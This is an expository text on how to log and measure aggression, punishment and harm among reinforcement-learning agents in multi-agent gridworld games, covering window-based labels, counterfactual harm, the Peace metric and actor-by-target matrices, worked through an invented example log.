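One beam may hit two agents. Beattie and colleagues describe two ways to detect pieces on the grid. A raycast finds the first piece in a line, so a beam built on it stops at the first agent in its path. A query finds every piece within an area, so an attack built on it can hit several agents at once. The zap beam in the copy of Clean Up is 3 cells long with a radius of 1, wide enough to hit two agents standing side by side. When it does, the log should contain two hits with the same attempt number. Without the shared number, an agent that fires into crowds will seem to fire more often than it does. The shooter may have been aiming at only one of the two agents, and their positions can suggest which one but can't prove it.

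Harm may also occur long after the action that causes it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) built a world with one poisonous kind of berry. Eating it earns 4 points, the same as any other berry, but 100 steps later the poison takes effect, and every berry the agent eats from then on earns only 1 point. An agent that then eats 20 berries earns 60 fewer points (20 × 3) than it would have without the poison. A log that recorded only the reward at the time of eating the poisonous berry would show a gain of 4 points.

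In this world the agent poisons itself, but the log would have the same problem if one agent could poison another's food. The researcher has to keep the event's entry open for a stated number of steps and add the losses as they occur. Events near the end of an episode can still look harmless. Episodes in this world last 1,000 steps, so a poisonous berry eaten at step 950 has no effect before the reset.

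Some harm has no particular target. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can fire planting beams that change the colour of unripe berries. Each agent has a preferred colour and earns 2 points for a ripe berry of that colour and 1 for any other. If an agent turns a red berry blue, some agent that prefers red may later get 1 point instead of 2, while one that prefers blue may get 2 instead of 1. Nobody knows when the berry is recoloured which agent will eat it. The change also affects other berries, because the chance of ripening depends on how many berries share a colour. The game's documentation describes "planting wars" in which agents repeatedly overwrite each other's colour changes. A log of zaps would not include these changes.

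When an agent changes a berry's colour, it is better to leave the target blank, record what the agent did and to which berry, and count the event separately from hits. The same method suits cases where an agent strips a tree. Naming the nearest agent as the victim of a colour change would be a mistake, since that agent may prefer the new colour.

### An invented log and a labelling rule

In the following invented log, four agents (A, B, C and D) share a world for 100 steps, and a hit removes its target for the next 10 steps.

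| Step | Actor | Target | Outcome | Target out of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | Hit | Steps 11–20 |
| 25 | A | – | Miss | – |
| 30 | A | B | Hit | Steps 31–40 |
| 33 | C | A | Hit | Steps 34–43 |
| 45 | B | A | Hit | Steps 46–55 |
| 60 | A | B | Hit | Steps 61–70 |
| 80 | D | – | Miss | – |
| 90 | A | C | Hit | Steps 91–100 |

There are eight attempts and six hits. To separate attacks from responses to attacks, a researcher can give each hit a label by a fixed rule that looks back over a set number of steps, called the window:

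1. If the target hit the actor within the window, the hit is retaliation.
2. Otherwise, if the target hit some other agent within the window, the hit is third-party punishment.
3. Otherwise, the hit is unprovoked.

People could label the hits instead, if they agree with one another well enough, and agents built on language models can state their own reasons for hitting. Anyone who applies a fixed rule to the same log gets the same labels, but those labels depend on the window the rule uses.

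| Hit | 10-step window | 20-step window | 60-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10, A hits B | Unprovoked | Unprovoked | Unprovoked |
| Step 30, A hits B | Unprovoked | Unprovoked | Unprovoked |
| Step 33, C hits A | Third-party punishment | Third-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
| Step 45, B hits A | Unprovoked | Retaliation | Retaliation |
| Step 60, A hits B | Unprovoked | Retaliation | Retaliation |
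| Step 90, A hits C | Unprovoked | Unprovoked | Retaliation |
| **Unprovoked hits** | **5** | **3** | **2** |

The agents' actions are the same in all three columns, but the number of hits labelled unprovoked falls from five to two as the window lengthens. B's classification changes most. A had hit B twice before B fired back at step 45, 15 steps after the second hit. B therefore counts as an unprovoked attacker with the 10-step window, but both longer windows classify all of its hits as retaliation.

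A more basic fault is that the 10-step window is too short to detect retaliation in this world, unless two agents hit each other on the same step. An agent hit at step 30 is out of play until step 41, so it cannot fire back until 11 steps after the hit. In the copy of Clean Up, agents stay out for 50 steps, so even a 50-step window would detect none. Researchers who use the same window for worlds with different removal times may mistake the effect of removal time for a difference in behaviour.

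One solution is to count only the steps on which the actor was in play. B's hit at step 45 and A's hit at step 60 then each come on the actor's fifth step back in play, and windows of 10 and 20 steps both give three unprovoked hits. A's hit at step 90 comes on its 37th step in play after C hit it, so it counts as retaliation only with the 60-step window.

Long windows have the opposite problem, because they pick up coincidences. Suppose the target has a 1 percent chance of hitting the actor on any step, whatever happened before. The chance that it did so at least once in the last $W$ steps is

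$$1 - 0.99^{W}$$

That comes to about 10 percent for a 10-step window, 18 percent for 20 steps and 45 percent for 60 steps. With the 60-step window, almost half of all hits would look like retaliation even if the agents ignored one another's behaviour.

The researcher should therefore state the window and show how the count changes as the window grows. In the invented log, again counting all steps, there are five unprovoked hits for any window from 3 to 14 steps, three from 15 to 56, and two from 57 upwards. The count of three holds over a wide range. The count is two only if a hit can still be a response to something that happened 57 steps earlier, which seems doubtful in a world where agents are out for only 10 steps.

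The labels also imply more than the rule can establish. The rule labels C's hit on A, three steps after A hit B, as third-party punishment, but C may have just wanted A's apples. With the 60-step window, A's hit on C at step 90 is labelled retaliation, which makes it sound like self-defence, even though the same rule labels C's earlier hit as punishment for A's attack on B. B's hit at step 45 and A's hit at step 60 are also both labelled retaliation, although A started the fight. If the log stores which earlier hit each retaliation responds to, a reader can follow the chain from step 60 to step 45 and back to the unprovoked hit at step 30.

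The rule counts only hits as provocation, not near misses or stripping a tree. If Gao and Ventresca's hub agent really was punishing the agents that depleted the trees, the rule would still label its hits as unprovoked when those agents hadn't hit anyone. To test their interpretation, a researcher would need to log depletion too and count it as provocation.

### Labels that the world supplies

Some worlds label agents as the game runs, which removes the need for a window. Köster and colleagues did this in their 2020 berry world (journal version 2022). Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, looked for berries of 24 colours. The berries grew back quickly, so there was little competition for food. In some versions, an agent that ate a forbidden kind of berry was marked. The other agents saw it change colour, but it could not see its own mark. The mark disappeared once another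 agent hit the marked agent with the beam.

The beam took points instead of removing its target, and the mark decided whether the shooter made a profit.

| Target | Target's reward | Shooter's reward | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | −35 | +15 (a cost of 20, then a gain of 35) | −20 |
| Unmarked | −35 | −20 | −55 |

A hit on a marked agent is correct punishment, and a hit on an unmarked one is misdirected punishment. If an agent hits a marked target with probability $p$ and an unmarked one otherwise, its average reward per hit is positive when $15p > 20(1-p)$, or $p$ above about 57 percent. Early in training, when agents fire roughly at random, $p$ will usually be lower than this. Agents have to learn to recognise the mark and to aim before using the beam increases their reward on average.

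Köster and colleagues trained separate populations in three conditions. The first had no taboo, so no agent was ever marked and every hit was misdirected. The second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the third added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a "silly rule". They plot the punishment counts over training, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

| | No taboo | Poisonous berry taboo | Poisonous and harmless berry taboos |
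|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected punishment | Fell fastest | Fell early, but some populations relapsed | Started higher, fell early and stayed low |
| Correct punishment | Impossible | Rose, then fell | Started higher, then fell faster and further |
| Avoiding poison | Not learned | Learned | Learned better |

Misdirected punishment fell first. This fits the payoffs, because a misdirected hit loses points for both agents, and agents have no reason to fire when there is no taboo. Correct punishment rose before it fell. Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as growing skill with the beam and the fall as agents beginning to obey the taboos. Agents also ate fewer forbidden berries as correct punishment fell, which is good evidence for the second interpretation.

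The fall in correct punishments could mean either that agents broke the taboos less often or that they stopped punishing offences. The time that agents spent marked also fell steadily, but this could mean either that they broke the taboos less often or that others hit them sooner afterwards. Counting the forbidden berries eaten makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. A log of punishments should therefore include the offences that nobody punished.

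Some populations with a single taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents often after they had learned not to, while populations with two taboos stayed accurate. Köster and colleagues suggest that the second taboo gave agents more practice, but they leave the cause to future work. The two-taboo populations also earned more in total than the one-taboo populations in the middle of training, but this difference did not last to the end. It was significant in the third and fourth tenths of training after correction for multiple comparisons.

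The mark reliably shows whether the target had broken the game's rule since it was last punished. It shows much less about the agent that fired. Hitting a marked agent earns 15 points, nearly as much as eating four berries, so an agent that does it often may be doing it for the points, with no regard for the taboo. The mark also doesn't show that the target had harmed anyone. The silly rule marks agents for eating harmless food, and even the poisonous berry hurts only the agent that eats it. Under the window rule, a hit on a marked agent that had never fired at anyone would count as unprovoked, whereas Köster and colleagues would count it as correct punishment.

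Some misdirected hits may also be mistimed attempts to hit a marked agent. If two agents aim at the same marked agent and one fires a step earlier, the mark is gone by the time the other's beam arrives. The slower agent then loses 20 points and adds to the misdirected count, just as if it had picked a target at random. Recording when each mark appeared and disappeared would let a researcher separate these late shots from indiscriminate ones.

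### Comparing harm with what would otherwise have happened

Neither a window nor a mark measures how much harm a hit did. The number of steps lost is only a rough guide, since the loss also depends on how much food the target missed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, propose comparing what happened with what would have happened if the actor had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. In simplified form, the harm is

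$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\right)\right]$$

Here $U_{\text{actual}}$ is how well the target did, $U_{\text{default}}$ is how well it would have done under the default action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways things could have gone, given what happened. Taking the maximum with zero stops benefits in some cases from cancelling out harm in others.

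In their medical example, half of all patients with a disease survive without treatment. One drug cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80 percent survive (50 + 0.6 × 50). Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 80 percent also survive, but half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, which is 10 percent of all patients (0.2 × 50).

A simulator can approximate what would have happened without a shot, which nobody can observe with people. The researcher saves the complete state of the world just before the shot, including the random number generators, then reruns the simulation from that point with the agent doing nothing for that step. In the invented log, B lost 10 steps to each of A's hits at steps 10 and 30. A replay might show that B also lost four apples because of the first hit but none because of the second. The log would need extra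 columns for the default action, the length of the replay, the number of replays, and each agent's reward with and without the shot.

Replays would also help when harm is delayed or has no recorded target. If an agent turns a red berry blue, comparing the original run with a replay in which it leaves the berry alone will show which agents the change left worse off, so researchers no longer have to guess the victims. The replay must be long enough for the loss to appear, but the longer it runs, the more the two versions differ for unrelated reasons. Once one agent takes a different path, the others respond to it, so a single replay may show a large difference that is mostly due to chance. Averaging over many replays reduces this problem but takes more computing time.

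The choice of default action is more debatable. If A does nothing instead of firing, B may eat undisturbed. If A walks to the tree instead, it may take the apples that B would have eaten, and the shot will appear to have done less harm. Both defaults are reasonable, but the first measures the full effect of the shot, while the second measures the harm that aggression adds to ordinary competition.

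A simple replay can also miss harm when several agents attack together. Suppose A and C both hit B on the same step. If either agent had not fired, the other's beam would still have removed B. The formula therefore assigns no harm to either agent, although B lost 10 steps.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a formal theory of causation in which a shot can be a cause, or part of one, even when another shot would have had the same result. The theory also compares the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of relying only on a default action. If A and C both shoot B, and B could normally expect to stay in play, then being removed falls below that level and A and C share in causing it. To apply the theory, a researcher has to write down a causal model of the episode and decide what B could normally expect, which takes more judgement than rerunning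 the simulator. This may still be worth doing in environments where agents often attack in groups, since a researcher using simple replays could conclude that none of the attackers caused the harm.

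## Turning events into rates of aggression, victimisation and peace

Most published scores are much simpler than a replay. The researcher counts one kind of event in the log and may then divide the count by a number of steps. The division is easier to get wrong than the count, because an agent that others keep removing from play has fewer steps in which to act.

In the formulas below, an episode has $T$ steps and $N$ agents. Agent $i$ makes $a_i$ attempts, lands $h_i$ hits, receives $v_i$ hits and loses $\ell_i$ steps to the hits it receives. Its active steps are the $T_i = T - \ell_i$ steps when it is in play.

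| Score | Formula | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw beam count | $a_i$ | Every shot in an episode | Targets, outcomes and time out of play |
| Beam-use rate | $a_i / T_{\text{both}}$ | Shots, relative to the steps when both of two agents are in play | Outcomes; awkward for larger groups |
| Shots per active step | $a_i / T_i$ | How readily an agent fires when it can | Whether there was anyone to hit |
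| Hits per active step | $h_i / T_i$ | Shots that land | Failed attempts, and shots that keep rivals away |
| Hits received | $v_i$, or $v_i / T_i$ | How often others strike the agent | What each hit took from it |
| Steps lost | $\ell_i$ | Time out of play | The food missed in that time |
| Peace | $N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell_i$ | Average number of agents in play | Who fired and who lost the steps |

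In the invented log, an episode lasts 100 steps and each hit removes its target for 10 steps. The scores for individual agents are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active steps | 80 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Shots | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shots per active step | 0.0625 | 0.0143 | 0.0111 | 0.0100 |
| Hits landed per active step | 0.0500 | 0.0143 | 0.0111 | 0 |
| Hits received | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
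| Hits received per active step | 0.0250 | 0.0429 | 0.0111 | 0 |
| Steps lost | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A is the most aggressive agent on every measure, and B is the most victimised. A is also the second most victimised, so labelling each agent as either an aggressor or a victim would lose information, even in a log this small.

### When the victim is often absent

B, C and D each fired one shot, so they are equally aggressive by raw count. Per active step, B's rate is 43 percent higher than D's, entirely because A attacked B and kept it out of play for 30 steps. This raised B's aggression rate by reducing the number of active steps its one shot is divided by.

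The raw count measures how much B shot at the others, so it suits adding up harm. The rate estimates how readily B fires when it has the chance, which is usually more useful for comparing policies.

The rate is unreliable when an agent has few active steps. An agent that fires once in 10 active steps scores 0.1, well above A's 0.0625, even though random exploration could have produced that one shot. Averaging rates over episodes makes the problem worse. If an agent fires once in 10 active steps in one episode and once in 100 in the next, the average of its two rates is 0.055, but two shots in 110 steps is a rate of only 0.018. Dividing total shots by total active steps across episodes is safer.

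Leibo and colleagues used the time when both agents in Gathering were in play as the denominator, which makes sense for two players because firing at an absent rival achieves nothing. The method does not extend well to groups. All four agents in the invented log are in play together on only 47 of the 100 steps, which gives A a rate of 0.106 (5/47). C hit A with its only shot, at step 33, but B was out at the time, so a researcher who counted only shots fired with everyone present would score C at zero. In a group of a dozen agents that tag each other constantly, there may be almost no steps with everyone present.

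A more workable version counts the steps on which the shooter and at least one other agent are in play. In the invented log, this gives the same figures as counting active steps. If the log records positions, the researcher can count only the steps on which another agent is within reach of the beam.

The denominator matters even more for victims. In a 1,000-step game where each hit removes its target for 25 steps, an agent that others shoot on every step it is in play can receive at most 39 hits, because it is out for the rest of the episode. That is only about twice as many hits as an agent that receives 20, but its rate per step in play is about 25 times as high.

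| | Hit whenever in play | Hit 20 times | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits received | 39 | 20 | About 2 |
| Steps lost | 961 | 500 | About 2 |
| Hits received per active step | 1.00 | 0.04 | 25 |

The first agent received about twice as many hits, but its risk of being hit while in play was 25 times as high. The raw count understates this difference because the removal time limits how many hits an agent can receive. With removals of 50 steps, the same agent could receive only 20 hits, and a researcher comparing the two games by hits received would wrongly conclude that longer removals had made the agent safer.

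Hits received and steps lost give nearly the same information when every hit removes its target for the same time. They differ more when a hit lands near the end of an episode, or when hits have different effects. Steps lost can also understate the harm. In the orchard of *OpenSocialJax*, for example, a target removed for 12 steps must then walk 8 steps back to the trees, so the full loss is 20 steps.

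### Raw counts among networked agents

Gao and Ventresca use the simplest score in the table, the raw beam count. They describe a penalty for being hit but no removal from play, so presumably every agent is active throughout and the count needs no correction for absence. Their results from different stages of training show why the count is hard to interpret.

The figures below are for agents rewarded for the apples of everyone they are directly linked to, averaged over five training runs.

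| | Wheel: hub | Wheel: others | Star: hub | Star: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After early exploration | 1.23 | 2.30–3.56 | 1.22 | 6.71–40.62 |
| Middle of training | 46.40 | 21.14–29.85 | 503.17 | 82.79–146.90 |
| End of training | 16.56 | 2.79–13.45 | 18.51 | 13.33–24.52 |

The hub starts as the least aggressive of the wheel's five agents and becomes the most aggressive, so measuring it only in the first stage would miss this change.

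The units of these figures are unclear, though. The paper's table labels them "mean summed" aggressiveness for each stage. Plots of agents with other preferences run only from 0 to 0.15 at the end of training, which suggests that the table sums values over many episodes. If it does, the figures can't be compared between stages, which differ in length, or with beam counts from other studies. Comparisons within a stage should still hold, since all five agents played the same episodes.

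Gao and Ventresca also tested a version in which an agent shared only the rewards of neighbours in the same triangle, a group of three agents all linked to one another. In a five-agent network with one triangle, one member usually ended up firing about three times as often as the other two. The two agents outside the triangle fired more than the members did throughout training, and collected more apples. Gao and Ventresca call shooting by the member that fired most altruistic punishment, and shooting by the outsiders selfish competition.

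In another version, agents cared about neighbours on the route to the best-connected agent. The hub of a star or a wheel then ended training with low aggressiveness, and the best-connected agents collected the most apples. So agents in the same position in the same network may shoot a lot or very little, depending on whether they care about the others or the others care about them.

### The Peace metric

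Other scores describe the whole group. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced four in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. They argued that no single number can track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests.

Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step:

$$P = \frac{NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i}{T}$$

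For the invented log, $P = (4 \times 100 - 60)/100 = 3.4$, out of a possible 4. When every hit removes its target for the same $n$ steps, and no removal is cut short by the end of the episode, the formula becomes

$$P = N - \frac{nV}{T}$$

where $V$ is the total number of hits. Peace is then just the group's hit count turned upside down and rescaled. Misses don't affect it at all, so A's shot at step 25 and D's at step 80 might as well not have happened.

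Peace values are hard to compare between games because the second formula depends on both the number of agents and how long each removal lasts. The same six hits would give a Peace of 3.7 if each removal lasted 5 steps instead of 10. Dividing by the number of agents (3.4/4 = 0.85) corrects for group size but not for removal time.

Peace can't detect attacks in some games. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses versions of Clean Up and of an apple game in which a zap sends its target to a random spawn point, apparently without taking it out of play. Every agent would then be in play on every step, so Peace would stay at its maximum however often agents fired. The paper instead reports the group's total number of zaps, which measures how often agents fire but not how many zaps hit anyone. In Clean Up, this total tended to fall during training under every learning method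 tested, and settled between 50 and 100 per run of the game.

The other three group scores depend on the agents' rewards, which are not in the invented log. Suppose that each apple is worth 1 point, and that A ate 20 apples, B 8, C 14 and D 18.

Efficiency is the group's total reward. Perolat and colleagues describe it as an average over players, but their formula divides the total by the number of steps. The invented group scores 15 by the description (60/4) and 0.6 by the formula (60/100). Later papers have used both versions.

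Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With $R_i$ for the total reward of agent $i$,

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

The differences between pairs of agents add up to 40, and the formula counts each pair twice, so $E = 1 - 80/480 = 0.83$. If A and B swapped their apples, so that the main victim had 20 and the main aggressor 8, equality would be the same. Equality lies between 0 and 1 as long as nobody's total is negative. Fines for being hit can make totals negative, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* reports an average equality of −3.06 for one set of agents in a game where a hit takes 50 points from its target.

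Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, it is about 500 if agents collect apples at a steady rate throughout, and much lower if they strip the trees early.

The letter P has several meanings in this literature. In payoff tables it stands for the punishment for mutual defection. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) keeps the three group scores other than peace, but uses P for the number of waste cells that agents clean.

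### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues devised their scores for a game in which twelve agents share a field of apples. Eating an apple earns 1 point. Whether a new apple grows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two cells of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1–2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3–4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
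| 5 or more | 0.10 | 10 steps |

A patch eaten down to one or two apples regrows at a tenth of the speed of a full one, and a patch with none stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps (the paper says 1,100 in one place). Each agent does best by eating quickly, but if they all do so, the apples stop growing back.

Agents can also fire a beam five cells wide that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. As in Gathering, neither agent gains or loses points from a hit. In similar experiments with people, participants could pay to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues considered removal more realistic than fines because it changes what happens in the game instead of only the scores.

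Each agent learned separately, from its own apples alone. Training went through three phases.

In the first phase, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety and which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents began by wandering at random and eating whatever they came across. They ate slowly enough for the field to stay healthy, and efficiency was close to the highest it would reach. Peace rose because the agents found no benefit in firing and soon stopped. A drop in random actions may also explain part of the rise. The agents picked all their actions at random at the start of training and only a tenth of them at the end, so accidental hits would have become rarer anyway.

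The second phase, tragedy, ran from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. The agents had become good at finding apples, and together they ate them faster than the field could regrow them. In a typical episode from the worst period, the last apple was gone after about 500 steps. The agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

In the third phase, maturity, the agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and eat the apples those rivals would have taken. They then learned to do this when apples were less scarce, and Peace fell steadily. Over the same period, efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their levels before the collapse.

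Perolat and colleagues explain this by noting that agents don't eat while they are out of play. Constant tagging therefore has a similar effect to reducing the population, which leaves enough apples on the trees for them to grow back quickly. We can estimate how much tagging this takes from the second formula for Peace. If each removal lasts 25 steps, keeping an average of one agent out of play takes 40 hits per 1,000-step episode (1,000/25), and keeping four out takes 160.

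A control experiment by Perolat and colleagues supports the explanation. When they disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability ended considerably lower than with the beam. No agent could be tagged out in those runs, so Peace had to be 12, its maximum, even when the apples ran out. The control also makes it unlikely that the agents in the main experiment simply learned restraint with practice, since the agents without a beam had practice too. The written comparison covers sustainability but not efficiency, so it is better evidence that tagging preserved the apples than that it increased the total harvest.

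Tagging may also have helped by keeping other agents away from the food. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to guard a small territory, using its beam to drive the others out, and it kept the apples inside in good condition. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map. The tagger moved over a smaller area than they did but collected more apples.

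Runs can have the same Peace even if hits are distributed differently among taggers and targets. A Peace of 11 out of 12 means about 40 hits in an episode. One agent may have fired all of them, or each of the twelve may have landed three or four. Nearly all may have struck the same agent, which would then have spent almost the whole episode out of play, or they may have been spread evenly across the group. A log of hits by actor and target distinguishes these cases, and Peace can be calculated from it.

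How easily an agent can guard a territory also depends on the map. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions and found that rewards were more unequal where a region had a single entrance that one agent could defend. The first agent to learn to defend it could take most of the apples for a long time. On one map, where the apples in one region grew back faster, the others never caught up. An agent guarding an entrance may not need many hits to keep rivals away, so this kind of exclusion could show up in the equality measure even when Peace barely changes.

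### Less peace, more reward

To find how much tagging is best for the group, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that tag with agents that don't and recorded the average reward for each mixture. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging no matter what the others did, so the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag. But the group's total reward was highest when seven of its members were non-taggers, and lower when everyone tagged or nobody did.

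Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern on a smaller scale in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, though they don't comment on it. They report Peace alongside the other group scores for a twelve-agent apple game with the same 25-step removal, which they call stunning. They also tested a two-agent version to check that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. The last column below contains totals calculated from their figures.

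| | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stuns, and both sometimes wait for apples to regrow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Only the first stuns | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Both stun and strip the trees | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The payoffs have the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the total is highest when one agent spends most of the episode stunned and the other faces no competition. They therefore fail the condition 2R > T + S, which Leibo and colleagues require of a social dilemma, because 2R is 0.60 and T + S is 0.89. A researcher who judged this game by total reward would prefer the outcome in which one agent gets nothing, and would see the problem only by checking equality or the individual scores. The table also shows that aggression doesn't raise the total by itself, since the agents do far worse when both attack than when neither does.

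Peace and reward can also rise together. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten agents in a version of the commons game where each agent forms opinions of the others from what it sees. An agent loses standing if, for instance, it eats one of the last two apples an observer can see or fires at an agent in good standing. They added each agent's reputation to its reward at every step.

| | Apples per agent late in training | Peace |
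|---|---|---|
| No reputation | About 50, after an early peak near 67 | Lowest |
| Opinions kept private | Above 110 | Higher |
| Opinions shared with agents nearby | Above 110 | Higher |
| Opinions shared with everyone | Above 110, the most of all | Slightly below the other two reputation versions |

Averaged over ten runs, all three versions with reputation were more peaceful than the baseline and collected more than twice as many apples. Among the three, sharing opinions with everyone gave the most apples but slightly less peace and less equality. Wu and Silva suggest that when everyone knows about an agent's bad reputation, everyone shoots at it, and it struggles to recover.

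The baseline agents' harvest in this study collapsed and stayed low, without the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw in 2017, even though the agents had a beam they could have used to reduce competition. The two studies differ in the number of agents, among other things, and Wu and Silva don't explore why the results differ. Not every group of self-interested learners can therefore be relied on to reach the third phase.

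To see whom the agents were shooting, Wu and Silva add a score called punishment accuracy:

$$PA = \frac{\text{tags on agents with a negative reputation}}{\text{all tags}}$$

The invented log shows what this adds. Suppose every agent starts in neutral standing, everyone sees every hit, and an agent's standing falls only when it hits someone who is not in bad standing. A falls into bad standing at step 10 by hitting B. The hits on A at steps 33 and 45 are then hits on an agent with a negative reputation, so C and B keep their good standing, and all four of A's hits are on agents in good standing. Punishment accuracy is 2 out of 6 for the group, 0 out of 4 for A, and 1 out of 1 for B and for C. (Wu and Silva's text defines the score over all uses of the beam, which would include the two misses and give 2 out of 8.)

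This needs no time window to separate A from the agents that fired back. A's hit on C at step 90 counted as retaliation under the 60-step window, but under the reputation rule C had done nothing wrong by hitting A.

In Wu and Silva's experiment, accuracy was highest when agents shared opinions with everyone and lowest in the baseline. This is limited evidence of a learned sense of justice, because the agents were in effect rewarded for choosing the targets that the accuracy score counts as correct. Firing at an agent in good standing lowers the shooter's own reputation, and a perfect reputation gives as much reward at every step as eating an apple.

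## Finding who attacks whom

Punishment accuracy accounts for each target's reputation but, like Peace, it can't show whether one agent takes most of the hits or who lands them. A researcher has to count the hits for each pair of agents to find that out.

### The actor-by-target matrix

The counts go into a table, or matrix, with a row for each actor and a column for each target. The invented log gives this one:

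| Actor | Hits on A | Hits on B | Hits on C | Hits on D | Total landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Total received** | **2** | **3** | **1** | **0** | **6** |

B receives three of the six hits, all from A. A receives two, one from B and one from C. A is the actor or the target in every hit, so the log contains no evidence about how B, C and D treat one another. The two misses have no recorded target and are not included.

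Like the rates for single agents, the counts for pairs need correcting for time out of play, here by dividing by the number of steps when both agents are in play. A and B are both in play on 57 of the 100 steps, so A hits B at 0.053 per step (3/57) and B hits A at 0.018 (1/57). A and C share 70 steps, and each hits the other at 0.014 per step. A and D share 80 steps, and neither hits the other. A hits B most often despite sharing fewer steps with B than with C or D, so time in play doesn't explain the difference.

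Many studies publish too little data to build such a matrix. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* reports zaps as totals over training. Even the cooperative version of its agent zapped more when it played with standard agents. The paper interprets this as a sign that mixing agents trained by different methods can make play more hostile. In a group of more than two, readers can't tell from a total whether the extra zaps hit the standard agents or were spread across everyone.

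### How concentrated the harm is

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of all hits that the most-hit agent receives, which is 3/6, or 0.5, in the invented log. *Selection as Power* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for a different purpose, tracking the share of a system's selections that go to the agent it selects most often. That share rose towards 1 when the learning was unconstrained.

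The top share ignores how the remaining hits are distributed. A second measure uses all the shares. With $v_i$ for the hits agent $i$ receives and $V$ for the total,

$$C = \sum_i \left(\frac{v_i}{V}\right)^2$$

$C$ is 1 if one agent takes every hit and $1/N$ if all $N$ agents take equally many. In the invented log, $C$ is (4 + 9 + 1)/36 = 0.39, and the minimum for four agents is 0.25. $1/C$ is 2.6, so the hits are about as concentrated as if 2.6 agents had shared them equally.

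Both measures tend to be high when there are few hits. If each of the six hits had struck one of the four agents at random, some agent would have received at least three of them about 65 percent of the time. B's share of one half is therefore no evidence that anyone singled it out.

Neither measure shows whether a victim has one attacker or many. To find out, the researcher can calculate the share of the hits an agent received that came from its most frequent attacker. This share is 3/3 for B and 1/2 for A. If an agent is hit often but its share is low, the group is attacking it, which is what Wu and Silva suspected happened to agents whose bad reputation everyone knew about.

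### A repeated victim or a frequent neighbour

An agent may take many hits just because it spends a lot of time near the attacker. Counting the steps when both agents are in play doesn't rule this out, because they may be too far apart for one to hit the other. Suppose the invented log also stored positions, which showed how often each agent was close enough for A to hit it.

| Target | Steps within A's reach | Hits by A | Hits per step within reach |
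|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, A hits B and C at the same rate relative to how often each is nearby. B takes three times as many hits as C because it is nearby three times as often. A never hit D, but this is weak evidence that A treats D differently, because the same rate would predict only 0.5 hits.

This correction can also hide real aggression. If A chases B, B will be within reach on many steps, and dividing by those steps will make A look no more hostile to B than to anyone else. Recording which agent moved towards the other helps avoid this.

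A shuffling test uses the same positions. For each of A's hits, the researcher lists the agents A could have hit on that step and replaces the real target with one of them, picked at random. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often B would take three or more hits if A had no preference. If B was the only agent within reach all three times, every shuffle gives it the same three hits, and the log can't show that A preferred it.

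### David's score

Biologists have long built the same kind of matrix from pecks, bites and chases to rank animals. David's score, one way of ranking them, gives an animal more credit for beating opponents that win often, because a simple count of wins would reward it for repeatedly beating the weakest member of the group.

The method needs a winner and a loser for each encounter. *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies* takes them from competitions between mice in a tube. For the invented log, a hit can count as a win for the actor. If $h_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ hit $j$, then $i$'s share of the hits between them is

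$$p_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij}}{h_{ij} + h_{ji}}$$

A landed three of the four hits between A and B, so its share is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. A and C have 0.5 each. Adding up an agent's shares gives its wins, $W_i = \sum_j p_{ij}$, and adding up its opponents' shares against it gives its losses, $L_i = \sum_j p_{ji}$. The score then adds a second round in which each opponent's own record acts as a weight:

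$$DS_i = W_i + \sum_j p_{ij} W_j - L_i - \sum_j p_{ji} L_j$$

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted wins | 0.4375 | 0.3125 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Losses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
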